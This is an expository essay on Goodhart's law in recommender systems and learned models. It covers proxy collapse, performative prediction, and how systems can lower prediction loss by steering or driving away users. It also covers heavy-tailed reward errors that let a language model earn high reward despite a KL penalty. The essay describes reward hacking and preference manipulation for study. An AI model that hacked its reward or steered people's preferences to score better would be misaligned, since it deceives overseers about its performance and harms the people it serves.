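# Goodhart's law in systems that learn about people

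## What is a proxy for a human state, and what does it mean for one to collapse?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical measure tends to become a less reliable guide once people start basing decisions on it. An economist first formulated it about the money supply, and others have since applied it to schools, hospitals, police forces and machine learning. It also applies to software that learns about people, such as programs that predict what a person will click, infer what she prefers or guess her mood. Nobody can observe a preference or a mood directly, so the builders of such software have to score its performance on something else that they can observe.

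A news service might use software to decide which stories to put at the top of each reader's page. Its engineers score the software by comparing the probability it gives for each click with what the reader did. At the start this is a sensible test, because readers click more often on what interests them, so software that predicts clicks well has presumably learned something about their interests. Suppose the engineers then spend a year keeping every change that improves the score, and the score improves. The software may now model its readers' interests more accurately. But the same score could also result from the software filling their pages with stories that almost everybody clicks, which makes prediction easy but reveals very little about anyone, or from the readers themselves becoming easier to predict.

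The *target* is what the people running the service want to provide, or ought to, whether that is what the reader really wants to read or what does her good. The *proxy* is the measurable quantity that the engineers optimise in its place, here the accuracy of click predictions. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard the system searches for high proxy scores. Trying a million versions of the software and keeping the one that scores best applies far more pressure than trying ten. *Proxy collapse* happens when optimisation breaks the statistical relation between proxy and target, so that a better score no longer means a better outcome.

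Proxies stand for different human states, some more plausibly than others. Clicks stand for interest. Watch time, the minutes a person spends on a video, stands for enjoyment, on the assumption that people leave what bores them, but a video can keep playing after the viewer falls asleep. Ratings stand for satisfaction, at least among the people who give them. Survey answers seem closest to the target because the company asks about it directly, but people misremember, answer politely or don't answer at all. A model's confidence about its user can also serve as a proxy. If a chatbot assigns a probability of 95% to the user being annoyed, a designer may take that figure as a sign of how accurate the system's picture of the user is. Unlike clicks and ratings, this confidence can rise without the user doing anything.

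Human states are also hard to define. "What the reader wants" might mean what she reads in bed at midnight, or what she would choose on reflection. A central bank that relies on the wrong measure can check the inflation rate afterwards, but the news service has no equivalent figure, so it usually checks its proxy against another proxy.

### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England in the early 1970s, when central banks began to base policy on the money supply in the hope of controlling inflation. The money supply can be defined in several ways, and each bank tended to pick the definition that had tracked national income most steadily. Within a few years many of these relationships had broken down, often most severely for the definition the bank had chosen. In a 1975 conference paper, reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), Goodhart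 half-jokingly concluded that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

The version most people know came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Writing about the auditing of British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), she said that "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Hood and Piotrowska note in *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers* that she was following an essay by Keith Hoskin. Her example was the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less it distinguishes between them.

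Campbell's law is named after Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate their own programmes. Campbell held that the more a quantitative indicator is used to make social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, suggest that Campbell's law arguably came before Goodhart's.

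People often use the three statements interchangeably, but they differ. Goodhart's is about a correlation that someone tries to use for control, and it doesn't require anyone to cheat. Strathern's leaves out both the statistics and the word "tend", which makes it easier to remember but too strong if taken literally, because a measure can lose some of its value when it becomes a target and still be the best one available. Only Campbell's also covers damage to the process being measured. He described police departments under pressure to raise the share of crimes they solved, where a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. The pressure distorted the sentence as well as the statistic. This kind of damage matters a good deal for software that learns about people, because the "process" it measures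 is a person.

### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms by which the relation breaks, which none of these statements explains. They start from a simple model in which a system can be in many states. Each state *s* has a true value *G(s)*, the goal, and a measured value *M(s)*, the proxy. The regulator, their term for whoever is in charge, doesn't fully know *G* and so has to act on *M*. In the simplest case, the regulator accepts only states where *M(s)* is at least some threshold *c*. Raising *c* means more pressure. For the news service, a state might be one possible page of stories, with *M* its expected clicks and *G* its worth to the reader.

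*Regressional* Goodhart occurs whenever people select on an inexact measure. If *M* equals *G* plus random noise, choosing a high *M* means choosing partly for a high *G* and partly for high noise. A company that uses one day's mood survey to find its happiest customers will pick some people who are usually cheerful and some who just had a good morning. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the effects and say that no inexact measure can avoid it.

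*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the system into states unlike those in which people observed the relation. Someone who watches forty minutes of video a day may well enjoy it more than someone who watches ten, but a person who watches for eleven hours may be ill, lonely or unable to sleep. The relation may have been a simplification that worked only over the usual range, like a straight line drawn through a gentle curve, or it may have been correct over that range, with a different process taking over beyond it.

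Both of these effects can arise from selection alone, where the regulator chooses among states that already exist. *Causal* Goodhart requires an intervention. An app that opens its rating form with five stars already filled in will collect higher ratings even if users are no more satisfied. That intervention acts directly on the metric, but acting on a common cause of the metric and the goal can also weaken the link between them. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, a teacher trains students in general test-taking skill, which raises their scores on two different tests. The correlation between the tests is then likely to fall, because a trait that influenced both scores has changed. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the students need not be any worse off. But one score is now a less useful guide to the other, which weakens the case for optimizing it further.

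Causal Goodhart can occur even when the regulator understood the system correctly at first. Manheim and Garrabrant describe someone who builds windmills according to a model of local wind speeds. The model may be correct when building starts, but enough windmills will slow the wind and make it wrong. A service that models its readers and acts on them every day is in much the same position.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people who have their own aims. Once publishers learn that a news service ranks stories by clicks, some will exploit that existing rule by writing headlines that withhold the one fact the reader wanted. In other cases, the regulator creates the problem by offering a reward. In an old and possibly invented story, British officials in India paid for dead cobras, and people began to breed them.

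The four mechanisms often occur together, and they are even harder to tell apart when a system measures human states, because the person being measured can respond. A reader who notices that one idle click on a celebrity story brings a week of celebrity stories may stop clicking on things she is curious about. She means the service no harm, but her clicks have become a worse record of her interests because the service uses them.

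### Noise and collapse

Nearly every proxy for a human state is noisy, but noise alone doesn't mean a proxy has collapsed. Suppose a story's true worth and the noise in its score both follow bell curves centred on zero with the same spread. The best estimate of a story's worth is then half its score, so a story that scores 2 is worth 1 on average, and a story that scores 4 is worth 2. Higher scores overstate worth by more, but a story with a higher score is still worth more on average. Noise of this kind makes optimisation less rewarding than it looks, but not harmful.

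Collapse is different, as some invented numbers show. A service shows its readers 200 stories, 100 worth reading and 100 not, each to one reader. Readers click on 30 of the good stories and 10 of the bad ones. Of the 40 clicked stories, 75% are good, compared with 50% of all stories, so a click is imperfect evidence of quality. To raise the click rate, the editors then rewrite the headlines of the bad stories until readers click on 40 of them. Total clicks rise from 40 to 70, but only 30 of the 70 clicked stories, or 43%, are good, which is worse than picking at random. An engineer who looked only at the click rate would see a 75% improvement, even though a click is now weak evidence that a story is not worth reading.

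In the strict sense, a proxy collapses when a better score no longer goes with a better outcome. Manheim and Garrabrant use "collapse" more loosely, since they count the regressional effect as a Goodhart effect like the others. Regressional Goodhart with bell-shaped noise is not a collapse in the strict sense. The extremal, causal and adversarial mechanisms can each cause one, but need not.

A related way to draw the line is by ranking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys cases in which AI models earn high scores without doing what their developers wanted. It calls a proxy misspecified when the proxy doesn't rank the options in the same order as the true objective. By this definition, a proxy can be wrong about every option without being misspecified. If a rating form leads everybody to add one star, every rating is wrong but the ranking is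 unchanged, so a service that used the ratings to choose films would choose as well as before. Taken strictly, the definition also covers ordinary noise, because luck will sometimes put a worse film above a better one. Collapse differs from noise in that the proxy gets the order wrong on average, and does so among the options that the optimiser is choosing between.

### Bits, coins and forecasts

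Engineers who score a system on how well it predicts need to measure uncertainty and error. A coin toss is enough to show how the usual measures work.

*Entropy* is the uncertainty in a probability distribution. It is the sum of *p* × log₂(1/*p*) over all outcomes, where *p* is the probability of each outcome, and it is measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has zero because it always lands heads.

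*Log loss* is one kind of prediction loss, a penalty for predicting badly. If a forecaster gave probability *q* to the outcome that occurred, the log loss is log₂(1/*q*) bits. A forecast of 50% heads has a loss of 1 bit however the coin lands. A forecast of 90% heads has a loss of only 0.15 bits if the coin lands heads, but 3.32 bits if it lands tails. The loss for a confident error has no upper limit, and it is infinite if the forecaster gave tails a probability of zero and the coin lands tails. Squared error, another common prediction loss, is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0.

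Suppose the confident forecaster, who gives heads a 90% chance, predicts a fair coin. The surprisal is 0.15 bits for heads and 3.32 for tails, an average of 1.74. Even a perfect forecaster would average 1 bit, which is the coin's entropy. The other 0.74 bits come from having the wrong probabilities, and this excess is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) of the forecast from the truth. With *p* for the true probabilities and *q* for the forecast ones, it is the sum over outcomes of *p* log₂(*p*/*q*). It is zero only when the two distributions match. Unlike an everyday distance, it depends on which distribution is the true one. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time and the forecast is 50%, the excess is 0.53 bits instead of 0.74.

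Average log loss is therefore always the sum of two terms:

average log loss = entropy of the outcomes + KL divergence of the forecast from the truth

Studying a coin can help a forecaster reduce the divergence, but it doesn't change the coin's entropy. A reader's entropy can change, so a forecaster can also lower its loss by making the reader more predictable.

Three kinds of system use such scores. A *recommender system* is software that chooses which items from a large stock to show each person. It typically predicts from past behaviour how the person will respond to each item and shows the most promising ones first.

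*Reinforcement learning* trains software by trial and error. The software takes an action, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. If the training counts later rewards as well as immediate ones, the software can learn to give up a click today for several clicks next week.

A *reward model* supplies the reward when nobody can write down a formula for it. Developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers and, as Wang and colleagues describe, fit a model that predicts those preferences and scores new answers. Developers then train a language model to raise that score. They usually subtract a penalty for the language model's KL divergence from a reference model, because the reward model is itself a proxy and too much optimisation can make it a poor one.

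## How can a system grow more certain about people without knowing them better?

The rule that average log loss is entropy plus KL divergence applies to the readers of a news service as well as to coins, and one line of algebra shows why. Let *p* be the true probability of something a reader might do next, and *q* the probability the software gave it. Then

log₂(1/*q*) = log₂(1/*p*) + log₂(*p*/*q*)

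because adding logarithms multiplies the fractions, and the *p*s cancel. Averaging over everything she might do, with each outcome weighted by its true probability, gives

Σ *p* log₂(1/*q*) = Σ *p* log₂(1/*p*) + Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*q*)

The three sums are the expected log loss, the entropy of her behaviour and the KL divergence of the forecast from it.

*The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) gives the same split for every *proper* score, not just log loss. A score is proper if a forecaster can't expect to do better than by reporting the true probabilities. With squared error, the variance of the outcome replaces the entropy.

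Meteorologists have long split up their forecasting errors in this way, and they can treat the entropy as fixed because a forecast of rain doesn't cause rain. A news service chooses what its readers see, so it has more ways to become certain about them. *Learning* lowers the divergence by fitting the model to readers as they are. *Steering* lowers the entropy by changing what readers do. *Selection* lowers the average by changing which readers remain. *False certainty* raises only the software's confidence, without changing the readers.

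### Learning and steering

Suppose a reader chooses between a news story and a sports story every day and picks news 70% of the time. The table gives the service's average loss in bits per choice. Its figures, like those in the later examples about readers, are calculated for illustration and do not come from a study.

| She picks news | The service forecasts | Entropy | Divergence | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
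| 70% | 50% | 0.881 | 0.119 | 1.000 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.881 | 0 | 0.881 |
| 95% | 70% | 0.286 | 0.289 | 0.576 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.286 | 0 | 0.286 |
| 70% | 95% | 0.881 | 0.467 | 1.348 |

A service that knows nothing about a user forecasts her choices at 50/50, for an average log loss of 1 bit. Learning her habits perfectly lowers the loss to 0.881 bits, a reduction of 0.119. If the service then fills her page with news until she picks news 95% of the time, a perfect forecast has a loss of only 0.286 bits. Steering her has reduced the loss by another 0.595 bits, five times as much as learning her habits could.

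Even if the service keeps forecasting 70% after she has moved to 95%, its loss falls from 0.881 to 0.576. Its score improves although its forecast, which was exactly right before, is now 25 percentage points too low.

Steering needs some knowledge to work, since a 50/50 forecast has a loss of 1 bit whatever the reader does. Starting from that forecast, learning can reduce the service's loss by at most 1 bit minus the entropy of the reader's choices, and steering can then reduce it by at most the entropy itself. The potential gain from steering is therefore largest with readers of mixed tastes. For someone who already picks news 95% of the time, learning can reduce the loss by 0.714 bits and steering by at most 0.286.

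Squared error gives a similar result. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, lists *p*(1 − *p*) as the counterpart of entropy for squared error when there are two outcomes. The expected squared error is 0.25 for the 50/50 forecast, 0.21 for a perfect forecast of the 70% reader, and 0.0475 for a perfect forecast of the 95% reader. Learning about the 70% reader therefore reduces the error by 0.04, while steering that reader to 95% reduces it by a further 0.1625, about four times as much.

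Her entropy depends on what the service could know. If she reads sport only on match days, for example, a service that notices this will bring its loss well below 0.881 bits without changing her. The simplest approach is to define *p* as her probability given everything the service could have found out that day. Her entropy was then low all along, and the service's ignorance added to its loss through the divergence. In practice nobody knows how much there was to find out, so nobody can tell from a fall in the loss alone whether the service has learned more about her or steered her.

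### Selection and false certainty

Suppose half of the readers choose evenly between news and sport, which gives an expected loss of at least 1 bit per choice, while the other half pick news 95% of the time, which gives at least 0.286 bits. A service that predicts these probabilities exactly has an average loss of 0.643 bits. If the evenly divided readers cancel their subscriptions, the average drops to 0.286, even though the service has learned nothing new about the remaining readers and they haven't changed. The total loss drops too, from 64.3 bits to 14.3 if there were 100 readers at the start, so the engineers would have to count the readers to see the problem.

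Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, give the example of a media outlet whose inflammatory stories attract people with extreme views and put off moderates. The outlet's recommendation system can register this as an improvement. They point out that a system has an incentive to drive users away whenever some types of user are easier to predict than others. Their term *auto-induced distributional shift* covers any change in a system's input data that the system itself causes, including changes in who the users are and in what each user likes.

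Selection can also compound when a service retrains its software on its remaining users. In their review of this literature, *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) describe a "sampling feedback loop", in which a group supplies a smaller share of the training data each round and may eventually disappear from it. With less data about the group, the software will probably serve it worse, which gives its members another reason to leave.

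A system can be falsely certain about a reader because the entropy of its forecast is separate from the entropy of her behaviour. If it forecasts a 95% chance that she will pick news rather than sport, the forecast has an entropy of 0.286 bits whether or not that probability is correct. If it is correct, the average loss is also 0.286 bits. The loss is 4.32 bits on any day she picks sport, so if she picks news only 70% of the time, the average loss rises to 1.348 bits, more than the 1 bit lost by a 50/50 forecast.

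Log loss severely penalizes false certainty, provided somebody compares the forecast with what happened. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), a paper on forecasting tournaments, likens an infinite log loss to a gambler staking everything on the wrong outcome and being out of the game.

Log loss can expose false certainty only when there is an outcome to compare with the prediction. A news service records every click, but a chatbot that is 95% sure its user is annoyed may never receive evidence of whether the user was. If its designers reward it for reaching a confident view, it earns the same reward whether or not the 95% is accurate. False certainty therefore lowers the entropy of the system's belief without lowering its log loss.

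### When there is nothing left to learn

Steering and selection can do more than flatter a score. They can remove the thing the service set out to learn.

Suppose the readers are of two equally common types, news people and sports people, so the service starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about each new subscriber. It asks her one question, and the answer matches her type 90% of the time. The service is then 90% sure of her type, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty, so the answer provided 0.531 bits of information. If the service later turns 90% of its readers into news people, asking a randomly chosen reader the same question provides 0.211 bits. If it turns all of them into news people, the question provides no information, because everyone's type is already certain and any answer indicating a sports person is a mistake.

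Bröcker's main result, a split of the average score into three terms, makes the loss of information visible:

average loss = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration

Here *uncertainty* is the entropy of the outcomes across all readers together. *Resolution* is how well the forecasts separate readers who will do different things. *Miscalibration*, which Bröcker calls the reliability term, is the penalty for forecast probabilities that don't match how often things happen. Pohle interprets resolution as the information content of the forecasts and shows that uncertainty equals resolution plus whatever the forecasts leave unexplained. With log loss and a fixed list of possible outcomes, the unexplained part can't be negative, so resolution can't exceed uncertainty. Making readers alike therefore lowers the maximum resolution that forecasts can reach.

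Suppose half of a service's readers pick news 95% of the time and the other half pick sport 95% of the time. Uncertainty is 1 bit. If the service can tell the two halves apart, its resolution is 0.714 bits and its loss is 0.286. Now suppose it changes the sport readers' habits so that everyone picks news 95% of the time. Uncertainty falls to 0.286 and resolution to zero. The loss is still 0.286, so the engineers would see no change in the score. But the service's forecasts used to distinguish the two groups, and now every reader gets the same perfectly calibrated forecast.

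### Forecasts that change what they forecast

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general theory of predictions that influence their own outcomes. In one example, a bank judges a loan applicant to be risky and charges her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default.

The worry is much older than machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, trace it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change what people did and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a published forecast can still come true. If a candidate's share of the vote changes without sudden jumps as the published forecast of that share rises from 0 to 100%, at least one forecast must match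 the result it produces. A forecaster who publishes that number will be right, but this is no evidence that she knew how people would have voted without a published forecast.

Perdomo and colleagues carry the idea over to predictive models. Write θ for the settings of a model. When a company deploys the model, people respond to it, and the data they then produce follow some distribution *D*(θ). The rule that assigns a distribution to each model is the *distribution map*. The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment brings about:

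PR(θ) = Risk(θ, *D*(θ))

In ordinary machine learning, *D* would be the same for every θ. Here θ appears twice because the choice of model affects both the forecasts and the people. The distribution map doesn't distinguish between readers who changed and readers who left, so what this literature calls steering includes selection. The same model also always produces the same data, regardless of which models came before. This describes readers poorly, since their tastes depend partly on what they read last year, and researchers have since extended the theory to relax this assumption.

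Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide the performative risk in two. If φ is the model now in use, then for any new model θ

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, *D*(φ)) + [Risk(θ, *D*(θ)) − Risk(θ, *D*(φ))]

They rightly call this a tautology, since the added term cancels. Risk(θ, *D*(φ)) is the new model's loss on people as they behave now, which a company can reduce by learning. The term in square brackets is the change in loss when people react to the new model, and steering them makes it negative.

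The reader who picks news 70% of the time can represent current conditions. Suppose the new model forecasts 95% news and fills her page accordingly, which moves her to 95%. Its loss is 1.348 bits on her existing clicks and 0.286 bits after deployment, so the bracket is −1.062. An engineer who tested models only on stored data would reject this one as worse than guessing, but one who tested them on live readers, waited for the readers to adjust and kept the best scorer would choose it over a model that had learned her habits perfectly.

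*Performative Power* (2022) distinguishes *ex-ante* optimisation, which lowers the loss on existing data, from *ex-post* optimisation, which lowers the performative risk itself and so trades learning off against steering. The distinction also applies when the score isn't a prediction loss, because a firm can maximise clicks or profit either by serving people as they are or by changing them.

Influence can also make the score worse. Fybish and Susnjak contrast two kinds of hospital model. A forecast that a patient will probably die may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and when she then dies, the forecast looks accurate. A forecast that a discharged patient will probably be readmitted may lead the hospital to arrange extra care, and when she stays well, the forecast looks wrong. The more readmissions the second model helps prevent, the less accurate it appears. Prediction loss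 is a bad proxy for patients' welfare in both cases, because it makes the first model look better than it is and the second look worse.

### Stable and optimal models

When people react to a model, the usual remedy is to retrain it on fresh data. Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data it produces would return the same model. A *performatively optimal* model is one with the lowest performative risk. The two coincide in ordinary machine learning, but they can differ when people react to the model.

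Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The same model can describe how often a reader picks news, with squared error as the loss and invented values for the model's two constants. If the forecast is that she will pick news 50% of the time, she picks it 70% of the time. Each ten points the forecast rises above 50% increases her probability of picking news by two points.

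The service starts with a forecast of 50%, observes 70% and retrains to forecast 70%. The new forecast moves her to 74%. The service retrains to forecast 74%, and she moves to 74.8%. The process settles at 75%, where the forecast is exactly right and has a squared error of 0.1875. The engineers only fit the latest data at each step, but she still moved five points, from 70% to 75%, which shows that a service can change people even if neither its engineers nor its algorithm aims to.

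The optimal forecast is higher, at 83.3%. It moves her to 76.7%, so it exaggerates by almost seven points, and this error adds 0.0044 to the loss. But she has also become more predictable, which subtracts 0.0086, so the total falls to 0.1833. A forecast of 76.7% would fit her better as she now is, but if the service adopted it, she would slip back to 75.3%. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) makes the general point that the optimal model need not be the one that best fits the data it creates.

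Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since the company finds no reason in its data to doubt the model, although another model might have a lower loss. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining leads to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and curved enough and people don't react too strongly to small changes in the model. If any one of these conditions isn't met, retraining can fail to reach a stable model.

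They also prove that, under similar conditions, stable and optimal models lie close together. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, stress that stable models can be far from optimal. The two claims are compatible because the distance depends on how strongly people react. If raising the forecast by ten points raises the reader's probability of picking news by 2.8 points instead of two, the stable forecast rises only to 77.8%, but the optimal forecast rises to 95.5%, even though the reader then picks news 83% of the time. A service with more influence can therefore gain more by departing from the forecast that honest retraining would reach.

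### Russell's argument about clicks

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the best-known argument that recommender systems steer people, in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He wrote that social media companies typically design their software to maximise clicks. Russell argued that the software can get more clicks by changing people's preferences to make them more predictable than by showing them what they already like, because it can then supply them with items they are likely to click. People with more extreme political views, he added, tend to be more predictable in this way. He argued that the software therefore learns to push people towards such views, and he presented this as already happening.

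The argument moves quickly from predictability to clicks, but a reader who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable and earns the company nothing. Predictability helps a click maximiser only if there is something the predictable reader reliably clicks, as there is in the example of news and sport. Suppose the service shows the reader in that example one story a day, and she clicks if it is the kind she would have picked. Showing news gets 70 clicks per hundred days at first and 95 after she has changed. Whether political extremes work like this is an empirical question.

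Russell's conclusion needs three further premises. One is *influence*, meaning that what the service shows people changes what they click on later by enough to matter. Nudging someone towards a channel whose next video she will want to see is fairly easy, but changing what she wants is harder.

Another is a *horizon* long enough for the change to gain more clicks than it loses. Suppose turning the reader into a 95% news reader takes 30 days of stories that she clicks only half the time. The service loses 6 clicks in that time. It then gains a quarter of a click a day, makes up the loss in another 24 days, and is about 78 clicks ahead by the end of a year. A system trained to maximise only today's click would never begin. Such a *myopic* system can still change people by accident, as the retraining example did, but it won't give up any clicks to do so.

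The system also needs enough *search* to discover that the strategy works. The strategy's effects are delayed and small compared with the ordinary noise in people's behaviour, and showing people what they already like may work much better. By the usual rule of thumb, an engineer who wants to detect a rise from 70% to 71% in a simple experiment needs about 33,000 readers in each group, each making one choice. A small newspaper would struggle to find that many readers, while a large platform could run many such experiments at once.

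Krueger and colleagues offer terms that fit these premises. An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would raise the score, *revealed* to a particular learner if that learner would come to act on it given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the learner does act on it. A system's influence on people makes the incentive to steer them present. A myopic design may keep that incentive from being revealed, though small experiments by Krueger and colleagues show that an outer layer of training, which compares whole learners by their results, can reveal it again. Limited search may keep a system from pursuing even a revealed incentive. Russell makes a good case that the incentive is present in click maximisation, but his claim about existing platforms requires that it also be revealed and pursued.

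In a later essay, *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell makes the more cautious claim that a machine may gradually mould a person's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. He notes that culture and propaganda already do this, and asks whether the machine should serve the person she is today or the one she will be in thirteen years' time. The same difficulty arises in judging how much harm steering has done. The reader who now picks news 95% of the time may sincerely prefer it, and the service suits her present preferences better than before, but it has stopped showing her much of what she originally wanted. Asking her which preferences to judge by may not settle the matter, because the service has already influenced her.

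## When does harder optimisation merely stop helping, and when does it do harm?

An editor at the news service chooses the highest-scoring of *n* candidate stories for the top of the front page. Engineers call this *best-of-n* selection, and a larger *n* means more optimisation pressure. Each story's score (the proxy) is its true worth to readers (the target) plus an error. As in the earlier example of noisy scores, worth and error are independent and follow the same bell curve, here the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

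With 100 candidates, the winning score averages about 3.55. On average half of that is error, so the winning story's expected worth is only about 1.77. An editor who expected a worth of 3.55 will be disappointed, but choosing by score is still much better than picking a story at random, which has an expected worth of zero.

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), a paper on decision analysis. Even when each estimate is unbiased, the option with the highest estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated, which is regressional Goodhart from the point of view of the person choosing. The average gap between the chosen option's score and its worth grows from 1.09 with ten candidates to 2.72 with ten thousand. But its expected worth grows by exactly as much, so a longer search still leads to a better choice on average.

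### Errors with heavy tails

Now suppose that one story in a thousand has a faulty click counter, which adds a random amount between zero and a million to its score, whatever the story is worth. The last column of the table shows how this affects the editor's choice.

| Candidates | Winning score, no faults | Expected worth, no faults | Expected worth, some faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
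| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

A hundred candidates usually include no faulty story, so the editor loses little. Ten thousand include about ten faulty stories, and the one with the biggest fault wins. Its score is around 900,000, but its expected worth is that of a story picked at random.

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. A click counter has a maximum, so its errors can't strictly be heavy-tailed, but they behave that way over the range that matters here. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general result that if the error is independent of the target and has a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting for ever higher proxy values eventually returns the average target to what it was without selection. They call this "catastrophic",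 although the theorem describes the loss of earlier gains rather than a fall below the starting point.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the same proxy, the sum of target and error, and classifies outcomes by the correlation between proxy and target among the top scorers. In *weak* Goodhart this correlation falls to zero and further optimisation is useless, while in *strong* Goodhart it turns negative and further optimisation is harmful. When the target and error are both bell-shaped, the correlation fades so slowly that the average target keeps rising. When the target has an upper limit and the errors are exponential, the average target climbs to a plateau. If the errors instead follow a power law, a common kind of heavy tail, the result is strong Goodhart.

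The correlation turns negative because the larger a power-law error has to be, the further it tends to overshoot. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's cases, errors above any given size average two-thirds more than that size. Suppose a story needs a score of 10 to be considered. A story worth 1 needs an error of at least 9, and errors that large average 15, so its average score when it passes is 16. A story worth 0 needs an error of at least 10, and errors that large average 16.7, so its average score is 16.7. Among the stories that pass, the worse ones therefore tend to score higher.

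Even strong Goodhart does not always leave people worse off than at the start. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's plot of this case, the average value of the target rises, then falls sharply and ends at the average for unselected candidates. Optimising too far past the peak therefore loses the earlier gains.

A high overall correlation between proxy and target offers little protection against harm from harder optimisation. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that even with a correlation of 0.99, selecting less than the top 14% of candidates can be counter-productive. But in another of their cases, where the target also had a power-law tail, selection became counter-productive only at about the top one in four million.

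Kwa and colleagues show that when errors are heavy-tailed, the usual penalty on a language model's KL divergence from a reference model can fail to protect the target. Suppose the reference model gets a reward above 1,000 once in a billion answers. A new model that gives such answers one time in a hundred gains at least 10 in average reward, with a divergence of about 0.22 bits. If rewards above a million occur once in a billion billion answers, as they would under the same power law, a model that gives those answers once in 100,000 gains just as much with a divergence of only 0.0004 bits. Such a model behaves almost exactly like the reference model, and its answers are no better on average, but its average reward can be arbitrarily high.

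Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy-tailed errors in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found scores that mostly looked bell-shaped. They also searched for texts with extreme rewards but found only modest rewards. This is some evidence against heavy tails in those two models, although no search could cover all possible texts.

### When bad candidates have the largest errors

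In the examples so far, errors had nothing to do with worth, so the editor never did worse than a random choice. Suppose instead that one story in a hundred is deceptive and worth −3. Its error still averages zero but has a standard deviation of 5, because some deceptive headlines do badly and others do extremely well. None of these errors has a heavy tail.

Among 100 candidates, the one deceptive story scores highest about one time in ten, and choosing by score is still a good policy. Among 10,000, the highest-scoring of the 100 deceptive stories averages about 9.5, and the highest-scoring honest one about 5.4. The editor therefore nearly always picks a deceptive story, and would do much better by picking at random.

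El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove an extreme version, in which the target's average value falls without limit as optimisation pressure rises. In their construction, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the target, but its tail gets heavier as the target gets worse. They built the case to show what is possible, and it is not evidence of how often real proxies behave like this.

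Their small simulation of a recommender is closer to practice. A program recommends content to a user whose taste drifts towards whatever she has already consumed. The proxy is her satisfaction as predicted by a model whose only error is to underestimate how easily her taste changes. It gives her original taste the weight of 50 items of content, when the true weight is five. Across 100,000 versions of the program, the proxy had a correlation of 0.8 with her true satisfaction. But the version with the highest proxy score achieved a true satisfaction of 986, when the best available was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say this isn't compelling evidence about real systems. The figures also show only that the chosen version was far below the best, not that it was below average.

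### Features that the proxy leaves out

Even without random error, a proxy can do harm if it omits something valuable that competes for resources with the things it measures. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of features, such as the diversity of a news feed, and assumes people want more of each. Each feature has a minimum value, and increasing any of them uses limited resources. The proxy depends on only some of the features, and the optimiser can move freely among the feasible states until the proxy is as high as possible.

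Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted feature ends up at its floor. If one were above its floor, the optimiser could lower it, spend the freed resources on a feature in the proxy and get a higher score.

One example of the model is a content platform with four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy because the other two are harder to measure. Total value rises at first but later falls below its starting level, and the same happens if the proxy contains any other pair of features.

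The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two features, *x* and *y*. He calls them happiness and beauty, but for the news service they could be how clickable and how informative a page is. Neither can fall below zero, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can't exceed 20. The true value is *x* + *y*, and the proxy is *x* alone.

Suppose the page starts with *x* and *y* both at 3, for a value of 6. Some resources are still unused, so the optimiser can raise *x* to 3.58 without lowering *y*, which brings the value to 6.58. After that, it can raise *x* only by lowering *y*, and each further cut in *y* raises *x* by less. Cutting *y* from 3 to 2 raises *x* to 4, but cutting it from 2 to 0 adds only another 0.25. The page ends with a value of 4.25, well below the 6 it started with. If *x* and *y* had both started at 2, for a value of 4, the same end point would have been a small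 improvement.

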